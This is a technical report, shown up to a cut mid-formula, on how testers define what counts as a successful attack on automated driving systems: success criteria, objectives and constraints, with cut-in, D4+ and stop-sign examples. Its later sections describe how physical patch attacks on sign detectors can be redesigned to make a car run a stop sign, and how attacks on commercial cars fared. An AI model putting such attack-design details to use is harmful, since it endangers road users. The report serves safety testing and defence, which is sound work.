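# Specifying attack-success criteria in adversarial testing of autonomous driving systems

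## How adversarial driving tests work and where the success criterion enters

An automated driving system is the set of sensors and software that drives a car in place of a person. Adversarial testing is one way to look for its faults. The tester gives a search procedure or a learned opponent control over part of the car's surroundings, nearly always in simulation, and uses it to look for failures. This report calls the car under test the tested vehicle, though many papers call it the ego vehicle and some call it the victim. The adversary is whatever the test controls in order to make that car fail, such as another car, a cyclist, an object on the road, or a doctored camera image.

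Testers use adversarial methods mainly because dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which presents a testing platform, puts the rate of safety-critical situations at roughly one per 30,000 miles, so most ordinary test miles record nothing useful. Testers also can't list the dangerous cases in advance. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite. A scenario here means a road layout, the starting states of all road users and their behavior over time.

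Testers must define what counts as finding a failure. This rule, called the success criterion, takes the record of one simulated run and returns yes or no. It is often a single line of code, and if it is too loose, the search will find runs that satisfy it but aren't the failures the testers intended.

### What the test examines and what the adversary controls

Driving software is mostly a chain of parts. Perception turns camera, radar and laser-scanner data into a list of objects. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and braking. A test can target one part or the whole vehicle, and this choice largely determines what the adversary can change.

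Attacks on perception change what the sensors pick up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, sort them by how they reach the camera. A digital attack adds a small, bounded change to the image itself to make the network give a wrong answer. A physical attack has to work on a real object, using a printed patch stuck to a car, a texture wrapped around its whole body, or light from a projector or laser. The obvious success criterion for all of these is a wrong label.

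Attacks on planning and control usually manipulate the surrounding traffic rather than the sensors. For example, one method built into SafeBench chooses only a cyclist's starting pose, while another alters the entire paths of the surrounding cars. Some attacks target the sensors but are judged by what happens on the road. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a learned adversary distorts the driving agent's observations but is rewarded only for collisions.

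That last arrangement avoids a common problem, which is that a perception error may not affect how the vehicle drives. Zhang and colleagues describe a sudden glare that hides the car ahead for one frame. The tracking software downstream will very likely fill the gap, and even a lasting error does harm only when there is already little margin for error, such as when following closely on a highway. A tester who wants to know about crashes but counts missed detections will report many successful attacks that never changed how the vehicle drove.

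### Why the tests run in closed loop

Open-loop testing replays recorded traffic and compares the planner's output with what the human driver did, so the system's actions have no effect on what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such a test is inexpensive and reproducible but cannot measure how errors accumulate, how several road users interact, or whether the vehicle recovers from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, the tested vehicle's actions can change the rest of the run.

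A replayed cut-in can differ greatly from one simulated with the system under test driving. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a cut-in rebuilt from recorded data, with the open-source software Apollo driving. The distance between the two cars at the start of the manoeuvre was 7 m in the recording but about 36 m in the simulation, because Apollo had detected the other car and slowed down. In a replay, Apollo would have been judged on a 7 m cut-in that its own driving did not produce.

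Some open-loop scores are more misleading than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the plain distance between planned and recorded path has no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving scores. In its own comparison, newer, safety-aware open-loop scores ranked driving methods much as closed-loop tests did (a rank correlation of 0.90), though on only eight methods. This is of little help for adversarial testing, which is meant to show what the vehicle does when somebody interferes with it.

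Closed-loop results have their own weakness, because a crash in simulation depends partly on the simulator. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists controller details, simulator dynamics and chance among the factors that affect these results.

### One test cycle

In an example highway cut-in, the tested vehicle drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. An adversary travelling at 15 m/s moves over from the left and ends up in front of it, with 10 m between the adversary's rear bumper and the tested vehicle's front bumper. The drivable area, the part of the map where vehicles may drive, ends 1.5 m beyond the tested vehicle's right side.

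The cars close at 5 m/s, so they collide after 2 seconds if nobody reacts. If the adversary holds its speed, the collision is easy to avoid. Losing 5 m/s within 10 m takes a deceleration of 5²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s². A driver who takes a full second to react has 5 m left and must brake at 2.5 m/s², which is still moderate.

A search would treat the numbers in this description as dials. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran such a search on a cut-in of their own, and their set-up keeps the parts cleanly separate. It takes the vehicle under test, the permitted range of each dial, a "fitness function" and an "oracle". The last two are software-testing words for the search objective, a number that the search tries to raise or lower, and the success criterion. One cycle goes like this:

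1. The search proposes a batch of 15 scenarios. Each sets four dials: the tested vehicle's target speed, the distance that triggers the cut-in, the time the lane change takes, and the speed difference between the cars. The first batch spreads its values evenly over the permitted ranges.
2. The simulator runs each scenario with the driving software in the loop and records a trace of positions and speeds. In the detailed simulator a run took about 28 seconds on average.
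3. Two calculations score the trace. The objective returns a number for how close the run came to a violation, the smallest distance between the cars being a typical choice. The criterion returns a verdict: failure if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, fell below 0.5 seconds.
4. The search keeps the scenarios with the best numbers, mixes the dial settings of pairs of them, nudges some values at random, and sends the new batch to the simulator.

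The search stops after two and a half hours and returns every scenario with a failing verdict. It uses only the numerical score, not the verdict, to choose which scenarios to keep for the next batch. A search can therefore improve its score throughout the run and still return no scenarios.

Simulating every possible case is impractical. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also describes a scenario by four numbers (two speeds, a distance and an acceleration), which give 60,480 combinations even at fairly coarse steps. At 28 seconds each, that is about 20 days of simulation for one type of encounter.

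The experiments of Sorokin and colleagues also measured how much the verdict depends on the simulator. They kept the driving software and the criterion the same. Searches that used only a simplified simulator ran about 610 cut-ins per session, but none of the failures they found was confirmed in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator completed only 320 runs per session and found 129 failures on average.

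### Four ways of generating scenarios

What changes most between methods is the first step, the proposal, and each way of proposing makes its own demands on the criterion.

Parameter search, the method above, demands the least of the criterion, which only has to be computable from a finished trace. The objective must also distinguish between runs that end without a crash. If it were 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, every early candidate would score 0 and the search would be no better than random guessing. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) handles this in two stages, first collecting varied near-collisions and then using a proximity-based objective to turn each one into a collision.

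An adversary trained by reinforcement learning picks its actions while the run unfolds and learns from a reward. It needs feedback along the way as well as a verdict at the end. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained one that could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. At every step it earns up to one point for being closer to the tested vehicle than a safe distance, and a collision brings 30 points if it is "valid", which requires among other things that the adversary kept the safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. For a follower at 20 m/s behind a leader at 15 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s² for both and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the safe distance is

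½ × (20²/5 − 15²/5) + 20 × 0.2 + 5 = 26.5 m.

By that rule a crash after the 10 m cut-in would not count.

The reward and the verdict still differ. An adversary that hovered at half the safe distance for all 40 steps of an episode would collect 20 points without touching anything. Which events earn the bonus matters a good deal in practice. Humeniuk and colleagues also ran an older adversary that earned a reward for every collision, valid or not. It found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all its moves in advance and could not react to the tested vehicle. They think the untargeted reward is the likely reason.

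The third family starts from a model trained on recorded traffic, which can produce new trajectories that resemble ordinary driving. The tester then alters these trajectories to make them more dangerous. This is done on predicted paths, before the tested vehicle has responded, and often by following gradients, so the criterion must be computable on a forecast and usually differentiable. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a gentle and a strict way of doing this. Adding a term that favours collisions raised the share of scenes with a crash from 8.2% to 10.2%. Forcing the adversary's planned path to meet set conditions on contact point, heading and severity raised it to 46.4%. More than half the scenes still ended without a crash because the tested vehicle could still respond, and a planner with explicit collision avoidance reduced the crash share to 36.1%. These percentages include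 both crashes that a reference driver (a model of a careful, competent driver) would have avoided and crashes that no driver could have avoided.

In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) work backwards from a crash. They place an extra car in contact with the target vehicle and have the model reconstruct how the car got there. They argue that the usual simple objectives, such as "minimise the distance", yield overly aggressive paths that violate the map. Starting from the crash removes the need for such an objective, but the crash is based on the target's motion in the original scene, and a target that drives live can still brake.

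The newest family of methods uses language models. They write the scenario as text in a format that a simulator can run, and they are given the success criterion partly as a written instruction. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that the resulting files can be syntactically correct and still describe something implausible, so the instruction needs careful wording. The tuning prompt in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) tells the model to treat a gap under 2 m as a collision. It also tells the model not to let the smallest gap fall trivially at the beginning or end of the run, presumably because starting the cars almost in contact is the easiest way to produce a gap that small.

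In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), one language model writes scenarios for two adversary cars, and a stronger model gives it advice when progress stalls. The software rejects files with the wrong structure and clips speeds to between 0 and 60 mph. The rule that the two adversaries must not head for the same spot appears only in the prompts, and nothing checks whether the model follows it.

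### Criterion, objective, constraint and statistic

Papers use words like "metric" and "objective" for several different things. In the cut-in, "the tested vehicle touches the adversary" is a success criterion, which determines whether the attack succeeded in a single run. "The smallest gap in metres" is a search objective, a number calculated for each run to guide the search. "The adversary stays on the drivable area" is a constraint, a condition that a run must meet to count at all. "31 of 100 eligible runs ended in contact" is a summary statistic, which describes the whole batch of runs.

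The objective that guides the search and the final check for success are easy to confuse because they usually favour the same scenarios. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that when a method keeps the two separate, a sample can minimise the objective and still fail the check. They derive both from a single formal specification, using its robustness value, a signed number that measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates a rule. A language model drafts the specification, and each clause is labelled as the attack itself, a further requirement, the moment the attack becomes visible, or a check that the optimiser is not allowed to optimise for. Their cut-in specification requires an unsafe gap rather than a crash, and it rejects any sample in which the tested vehicle would hit the adversary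 if it drove on without reacting.

A constraint often enters the objective as a penalty. It then no longer rules out violations, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Dynasto uses both a penalty and a constraint. Its reward deducts points for an invalid collision to discourage it, and a separate labelling step enforces the constraint by excluding the run from the results.

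Two statistics can rank the same methods in opposite order even when the success criterion stays fixed. Ghazal and colleagues compared their method, Teach-to-Crash, with PAFOT, an earlier genetic search, and counted a run as a failure if it ended in a collision. Teach-to-Crash had the higher share of runs with a collision, 91% against 79%, but PAFOT had more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 against 136. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that a few PAFOT searches converged on placing a car right beside the tested vehicle, which produces a burst of almost instant crashes. If so, the problem is a missing constraint on where the adversary may start rather than a flaw in either statistic.

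SafeBench combines ten measures, including the collision rate and the average distance driven off the road, into one weighted score. Researchers can use such a score to rank driving systems, but not to determine whether a particular attack worked. Two systems may also receive the same total when one crashes slightly less but leaves the road slightly more.

### One cut-in, two criteria

Suppose one tester's failure criterion for the cut-in is "any collision" and a colleague's is "any departure from the road". Both sound reasonable. The table applies them to five possible outcomes of the run, with both cars 1.8 m wide and the adversary ending up squarely in front.

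| Run | What happens | Any collision | Any departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tested vehicle reacts after 1 s and brakes at 3.5 m/s². The gap shrinks to 1.4 m and then holds. | no | no |
| B | It brakes just as hard but reacts after 1.5 s, and hits the adversary at a relative speed of 2.7 m/s. | yes | no |
| C | It steers 1.9 m to the right and passes cleanly, with its right side 0.4 m over the edge. | no | yes |
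| D | It steers too late, clips the adversary's rear corner and slides over the edge. | yes | yes |
| E | The adversary overshoots the lane and crosses the edge itself. The tested vehicle brakes and stays in its lane. | no | yes |

Only run D counts as a success under both rules. A search using the first tester's rule will favor late braking and short gaps, while one using the second tester's rule will favor cut-ins that provoke a swerve. After a few hours, the testers would have quite different sets of scenarios and could draw different conclusions about the same car.

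A road departure like the one in run C can be expected, because the tested vehicle has to move over by at least a car's width to get past the adversary on the right and has only 1.5 m to spare. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a related experiment in which a vehicle comes up behind a slower one at various speeds and distances. In one of the two critical groups of runs, the tested vehicle crossed the road bounds. Whether run C should count as a failure depends on the criterion. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which defines failure for a training reward, counts either a collision or a road departure of more than 0.5 m. Run C would not be a failure under that definition, but it would still score worse than a run that stayed on the road, because the reward also penalises smaller departures.

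The definition of "collision" is not settled either. Run A counts as a collision under the 2 m rule from the language-model prompt, with the gap measured between bumpers, although the cars never touch. It would not be recorded as a near miss under the 0.5-second rule of Sorokin and colleagues, because its time to collision never drops below about 0.9 seconds.

In Run E, the criterion "any departure from the road" does not specify which vehicle must leave the road, so an adversary can succeed just by driving onto the verge itself. Zeng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing separate stay-on-road clauses for the attacker and the tested vehicle. Published off-road figures also differ in which vehicles they describe. SafeBench measures how far the tested vehicle strays from the road, while Li, Liang and colleagues report off-road rates of 10.0% for the adversary and 5.4% for the surrounding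 traffic.

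## Stating what a successful attack is meant to show

The two testers in the cut-in example judge runs B, C and E differently because neither has said what a success is supposed to prove, not because either made a mistake. Testers should write down that claim in ordinary prose before anybody writes code, in the form "If the attack succeeds, the following is true of the tested vehicle." The claim determines which runs should count. As Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, it also affects which situations to try. A robustness test needs small disturbances, to see whether the response stays equally small, while a safety test needs extreme ones.

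Testers usually have one of five purposes: finding defects, producing training data, analyzing security, gathering evidence for approval, or comparing systems. The same crash can be good evidence for one purpose and useless for another.

### Which failures count for which purpose

A developer looking for defects wants to show that the software does something wrong that an engineer can reproduce and repair. Any such failure counts, even without a crash, and each distinct cause counts once. Much of what a search returns doesn't qualify. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers generative simulators, which create the traffic as the run unfolds, and separates valid failures from duplicates, invalid scenarios and failures caused by the simulator. It also checks whether the simulator delivered the situation the tester requested. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night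 may produce a daytime scene with only cars, and a crash there wouldn't show how the software handles pedestrians at night.

Developers should also discard what Li, Sifakis and colleagues call false rejections, where a test fails a vehicle for something its brakes or engine could never have handled. Still, a loose rule does less harm here than elsewhere, because it is better for an engineer to spend some time on a false alarm than to miss a defect that may end up on the road.

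When successful attacks are used as training data, the claim is that a driving policy will improve by practising on them. The failures to keep are those that a better policy could avoid. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain that in an unsolvable scenario the policy receives the same large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action was better and tends to become overcautious. They adjusted a scenario generator to favour situations that a rule-based expert driver could survive. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds.

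Policies trained only on the solvable scenarios crashed in 33.3% of adversarial tests, compared with 35.8% for policies trained without this restriction. In normal traffic the figures were 14.8% and 16.0%, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated training runs. The evidence for a safety gain is therefore modest, although the restricted training took 27% fewer steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. The expert read the other cars' future positions directly from the simulator, so some of the "solvable" scenarios may be impossible for a driver that has to rely on what it can observe.

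A training run needs a good response as well as a good attack. Zeng and colleagues generate a path for the tested vehicle along with the adversary's, and the planner learns by imitating the tested vehicle's path. In their experiments, the size of the improvement depended on the time headway (the gap to the car ahead, in seconds) that their specification required of the response, not on the generator. A criterion that covers only the attack would omit this requirement.

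*RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three driving models on mixtures containing 0% to 100% adversarial scenarios and found that adversarial data could improve closed-loop driving, but that a larger share did not necessarily improve it further. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, add that training on behavior that is physically possible but extremely unlikely can make a policy too cautious. They would reserve such behavior for stress tests.

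In security analysis, rarity is no reason to discard a run, because the attacker chooses when to act. A successful attack is meant to show that someone with stated means could cause a stated harm and would have a reason to do so. To count as a success, a run must therefore stay within those means and achieve what the attacker wanted. A crash that also needs a sudden downpour doesn't count if the attacker has no control over the weather. Some analysts also require that the attack not arouse suspicion. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, looks for manoeuvres that seem innocent to an onlooker.

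Evidence for approval must support a judgement about risk on public roads. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety cases and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

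An attack result is therefore one piece of evidence in a larger argument, and it counts against the vehicle only if the vehicle should have coped. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises existing scenario generators for treating the collision itself as the goal, which mixes crashes that the system should have avoided with crashes that no reasonable driving could have prevented. For approval, only avoidable crashes should count, and only under conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Even then, the share of attacks that succeed does not estimate crashes per mile, because the search deliberately selects dangerous situations.

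Passing a test can be misleading too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a vehicle that approaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through. It passes, but nobody can tell whether it drove carefully or recklessly.

Comparing systems requires the most care over where the scenarios came from. If a tester searches for crashes against system A and then replays them on system B, A tends to look worse because the search selected for A's weaknesses. Cui and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence about the planner that produced it, not about planners in general. A fair comparison counts failures on scenarios fixed in advance for both systems, or failures from separate searches with the same budget, limits and criterion. It excludes crashes found on one system and replayed on the other, though these may still reveal real defects.

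Comparing vehicles only on the hardest cases is also weak because a vehicle that passes a hard test may still fail easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open autopilots for this kind of inconsistency and found it in most of them.

In run B of the cut-in, the tested vehicle reacts after 1.5 seconds and hits the adversary at 2.7 m/s. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. A developer would count it because a late reaction can be fixed. It is also suitable as training data and would weigh against approval, because a driver who reacts after one second avoids the crash with moderate braking. It can't support a comparison until the other system has faced the same cut-in. A security analyst might reject it because the car that was hit was the adversary's own.

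### D4+, a specification with a selfish attacker

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) built a test around an attacker who drives the first car in a line and wants to make two of the cars behind crash into each other while staying out of the crash. Malicious drivers can endanger human drivers too, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues see two differences with automated cars. An attack that works on one automated car can be repeated on a large scale with predictable results, and the attacker can be more confident that the car behind will not run into them.

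They took the success criterion from their own earlier work, Hernandez, Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *D4*, and wrote it in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Call the attacker's car 0 and the followers 1, 2 and 3. Let φᵢ stand for "car i and the car behind it are more than a safety distance D apart". The attacker succeeds if the run satisfies

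ψ = F(¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂) ∧ Gφ₀

The signs ¬, ∨ and ∧ mean "not", "or" and "and". F means "eventually", so the statement in brackets must be true at some moment of the run. G means "always", so the statement after it must be true at every moment. The whole formula means that two neighbouring followers come too close at some point, and the attacker never comes too close to the car behind it.

The harm thus needs to occur only once, but a single breach of the attacker's safety, before or after the harm, makes the attack fail. If cars 2 and 3 collide and car 1 runs into the attacker five seconds later, the run is a failure. A tester who cares about the attacker's safety only until the followers crash would need a different formula, with "until" in place of "always".

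The formula also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. Here the attacker controls one car and may not reverse. The tests were run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a straight highway with four cars in one lane. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues assumed that heavy traffic made lane changes impossible, so the attacker could use only the throttle and brake. The followers used adaptive cruise control, which tries to hold a set gap to the car ahead. In the first group of tests, the target speed was 20 m/s and the set gaps between bumpers ranged from 2 to 9 m.

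In the "persistent" attack, the attacker follows a fixed pattern with three adjustable numbers. One of the two search methods was Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of earlier results to choose the next attempt. Each setting had 100 runs. The table shows how those runs would score under two criteria at the four smallest gaps.

| Set gap | Runs in which the attacker crashed | Successes under "any crash" | Successes under the two-part rule |
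|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 m | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 m | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 m | 9 | 100 | 91 |

At 5 m every run ended in a crash, so the 91 runs in which the attacker avoided a collision must have involved crashes among the followers.

A tester who counted any crash would report 400 successes in 400 runs and conclude that the gap makes no difference. Under the two-part rule, the attack never worked at 2, 3 or 4 m, nearly always worked at 5 m, and succeeded 246 times over all the gaps. Also counting the table's 309 runs in which the attacker crashed as successes would more than double that total.

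This still understates the effect of a loose rule, because the search used the two-part goal throughout. A search for any crash would not have had to keep the attacker's car safe and might well have found ways to wreck it at larger gaps too.

The 300 discarded runs are still useful to a developer because they show that a following car on adaptive cruise control hits the car ahead when the set gap is 4 m or less. At 20 m/s a car covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, so the defect may be that the system accepts such a short gap. But the runs don't support the claim that a malicious driver could cause a crash and drive away from it.

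The results also don't show that very short gaps protect against this attacker. With a different pattern and search method, the attacker crashed in only 40 runs at 2 m, and another 38 runs ended without a crash. If this setting also had 100 runs, the remaining 22 attacks succeeded.

The 2024 version limited the attacker to fixed patterns. D4+ also let the search choose between throttle and brake every six seconds, under the same success criterion, and tried gaps from 3 to 15 m at three target speeds. Bayesian optimisation then found 1,840 successes with the line already at speed and 1,594 from a standing start. These totals cover more settings than the 246, so they don't measure how much the extra freedom helped. Successes were now most frequent at gaps of 7 to 9 m, whereas the persistent and similar fixed patterns had worked best at 5 to 7 m. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues suggest a set gap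 of at least 11 m as a defence. They chose that figure to address a security question, so anyone with a different purpose would have to redo the analysis.

### Where the formula and the claim can part

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use the word "crash" to describe the attack, but their formula contains only a distance, D, which they measure between the centres of the cars and give no value for. If the cars are 4.5 m long, a D of 4.5 m means contact, but with a D of 5.5 m, two cars that stop a metre apart would also count as having crashed. Anyone reusing the formula should state the value of D and check it against the length of the cars.

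Applying the formula to another road can also change its meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) kept the formula and trained an attacker that could also steer, first in a single lane and then on a multi-lane highway. In 1,000 samples on the multi-lane highway, the attacker found about 155 successes on average, compared with 118 for a sampling method. In the single lane, it found 104, compared with 528 for the sampling method.

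The formula's safety clause covers only the attacker and car 1. That is enough in a single lane, because no other car can reach the attacker. With several lanes, the attacker could sideswipe car 2 and still satisfy the clause. The test would also count two cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes as having crashed if it still measured distance along the road, as D4+ did.

*Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) describes a reward for causing a collision while keeping a safe distance. The intention is clear enough, but to match it on a wide road, the safety clause would have to cover the attacker's distance to every other car, in both directions.

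### A template for the test objective

A written objective can be short. Zeng and colleagues require every clause of a specification to name the car it may change and the cars it may take into account. They also fix the moment from which the tested vehicle may respond. When they instead optimised a cut-in against a vehicle that was already responding, the attacker kept adjusting to its response, moved in and braked to a standstill. The template therefore has a line for what the adversary does after the lane change. The entries below are for a cut-in test meant to find defects.

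| Item | Entry for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding defects |
| Claim that a success supports | The tested software fails to avoid a slower car that cuts in 10 m ahead, although moderate braking would be enough. |
| Tested vehicle | Named software version, right-hand lane, 20 m/s |
| Adversary and its means | One car from the left-hand lane at 15 m/s. It chooses when to start the lane change and how long to take. |
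| Start of the attack | The adversary's body first crosses the lane marking. |
| Must happen eventually | The tested vehicle touches the adversary after the start of the attack. |
| Must hold always | The adversary stays on the drivable area. It finishes the lane change at least 10 m ahead and then holds its speed. |
| Discard | Runs without a completed cut-in, crashes that don't recur on a second run, and repeats of a known cause |
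| Claims that a success does not support | How often this would happen on the road, or whether another system would do better |

Of runs A to E, only B and D succeed under this objective. A tester who cares about swerving off the road needs a separate objective to cover run C.

The result changes again if the purpose is security and the attacker wants to escape unharmed. The conditions that must always hold then include "nobody touches the adversary", so with only two cars on the road, a collision between them cannot count as a success and the tester must choose a different harm. If the tester chooses "the tested vehicle leaves the road", run C becomes the success, and B and D are failures.

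## Choosing the event that counts as failure

The cut-in template has a line for the event that must eventually happen, and "the tested vehicle touches the adversary" is one possible entry. Testers usually choose from the six kinds of event in the table below.

The 30 m and 180-second limits in the table come from *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). The paper disturbed the camera images of two driving systems in CARLA and scored the runs by the rules of a public CARLA leaderboard.

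| Event | Usual measurement | Threshold | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact recorded by the simulator | Any contact | Misses a red light run on an empty road. Counts crashes that another driver caused. |
| Lane departure | Distance from the lane centre, or share of the car's area outside its lane | Set by the tester | Misses crashes within the lane. Counts sensible swerves. |
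| Traffic-rule violation | Crossing a stop line, passing a red light | Once | Misses dangerous driving that breaks no rule the simulator checks. |
| Route deviation | Distance from the planned route | More than 30 m | Misses every crash on the route. |
| Standing still | Time without progress | More than 180 s | Does not separate a paralysed car from a cautious or boxed-in one. |
| Wrong component output | Share of camera frames with a missed or false object | Set by the tester | Misses whether the car drives any differently. |

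Without an attack, Transfuser, one of the systems that Sahu and colleagues tested, drove an average of 0.23 m from the lane centre. When they blurred every fourth camera frame, the average fell to 0.13 m. Judged by lane keeping, the attack improved the driving, but the car collided three times in that run.

A collision can happen because the other cars in a test don't react to the tested vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026), which trains the driver-assistance software openpilot, uses scenes in which the other cars replay recorded movements. If the tested vehicle stops on time but sets off late, the car behind drives into it. The scoring software also doesn't check traffic lights, so it can't record a red-light violation.

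A failure criterion based on lane departure may need a time limit as well as a distance. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues, whose patches on the road surface pushed a lane-centring system out of its lane within a driver's reaction time. Using that reaction time as the limit restricts the count to departures that a supervising driver could not have corrected, and excludes slow drifts that any driver would notice.

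Any threshold on deviation also has to allow for the deviation that occurs without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation measured in a baseline run of the same scenario without the attack. An attack succeeds only if the excess, averaged over a window of consecutive steps, is above a threshold. The window is useful because a single step could be noise, and an average over the whole run could hide a short but serious swerve.

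### Why fooling one component may not affect the car

Component tests are popular because they require few resources, and they suit claims about the component itself. Practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) use open-loop tests mainly for single components and closed-loop tests for the behaviour of the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in automated vehicles and found that they generally lacked tests of the whole system. In its own trial of stop-sign attacks, which covered 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted those for the vehicle.

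In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this gap. They tested three published attacks that use a printed patch to hide a stop sign from a camera, in five pairings of an attack with an object detector. They printed the signs at full size, set them up beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m to get a detection rate for each of nine distance bands.

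They then simulated a complete driving system approaching a stop sign and randomly deleted its detections of the sign to match those rates. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. Tracking, planning and control ran as usual. An attack succeeded against the detector when the sign was missed in a frame, and against the vehicle when the car crossed the stop line.

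The most effective attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time on average, and the average over all five pairings was about 45%. But no attack made the car cross the line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed.

The detector mostly missed the sign at distances where a miss would not make the car run it. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is too close to stop, about 15 m away at 30 mph. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. At that rate, if each miss is independent, as it was in the simulation, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

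The 71.2% figure is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from the RP₂ attack on YOLO v2, an older detector that in this set-up couldn't recognise even a clean sign from more than 20 m away.

| Distance to the sign | Clean sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0.1% or less |

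The average gives all nine bands equal weight and counts every missed sign as a success for the attack. Calculated the same way, the average miss rate for the clean sign is 66.4%. The attack added about five percentage points, all from the last 10 m, where even a car at 25 mph can no longer stop in time.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to take the vehicle into account. They optimised the patches only for the critical distances, from the minimum braking distance to the farthest point at which the detector normally detects the sign. They also weighted each apparent size of the sign by how long it appears in the camera's view during an approach. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. For RP₂ at 25 mph, it rose from 0% to 100%, while the success rate against the detector rose only from 71.2% to 87.8% overall, but from 33.1% to 84.6% within the critical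 distances.

The original result of zero depends on both the vehicle and the attacks. In a further test at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, one unmodified attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² and in none when it braked at 6 m/s². Random deletion may also make the attacks look weaker than they are, because real misses can occur many times in a row. Some component attacks affect the car's driving without redesign. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs.

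### What tests on commercial cars have changed

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same three attacks on four production cars. They drove past altered stop signs and speed-limit signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which for a speed limit is the moment of passing the sign.

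In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the detector used to design the attack, the attack failed all three times. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against detectors the attacks weren't designed for.

One likely cause is memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still responded where the sign had stood. A car that remembers signs has to recognise each one only once, so an attack that hides a real sign must work during the whole approach, while an attack that presents a fake sign has to work only for a moment.

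They turned this into a formula. Suppose the car can see the sign over a distance d, drives at speed v and needs t seconds to memorise it. It then has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If the attack succeeds in a share f of frames at every distance, and the chances are independent, then

hiding a real sign works with probability fᵐ, and
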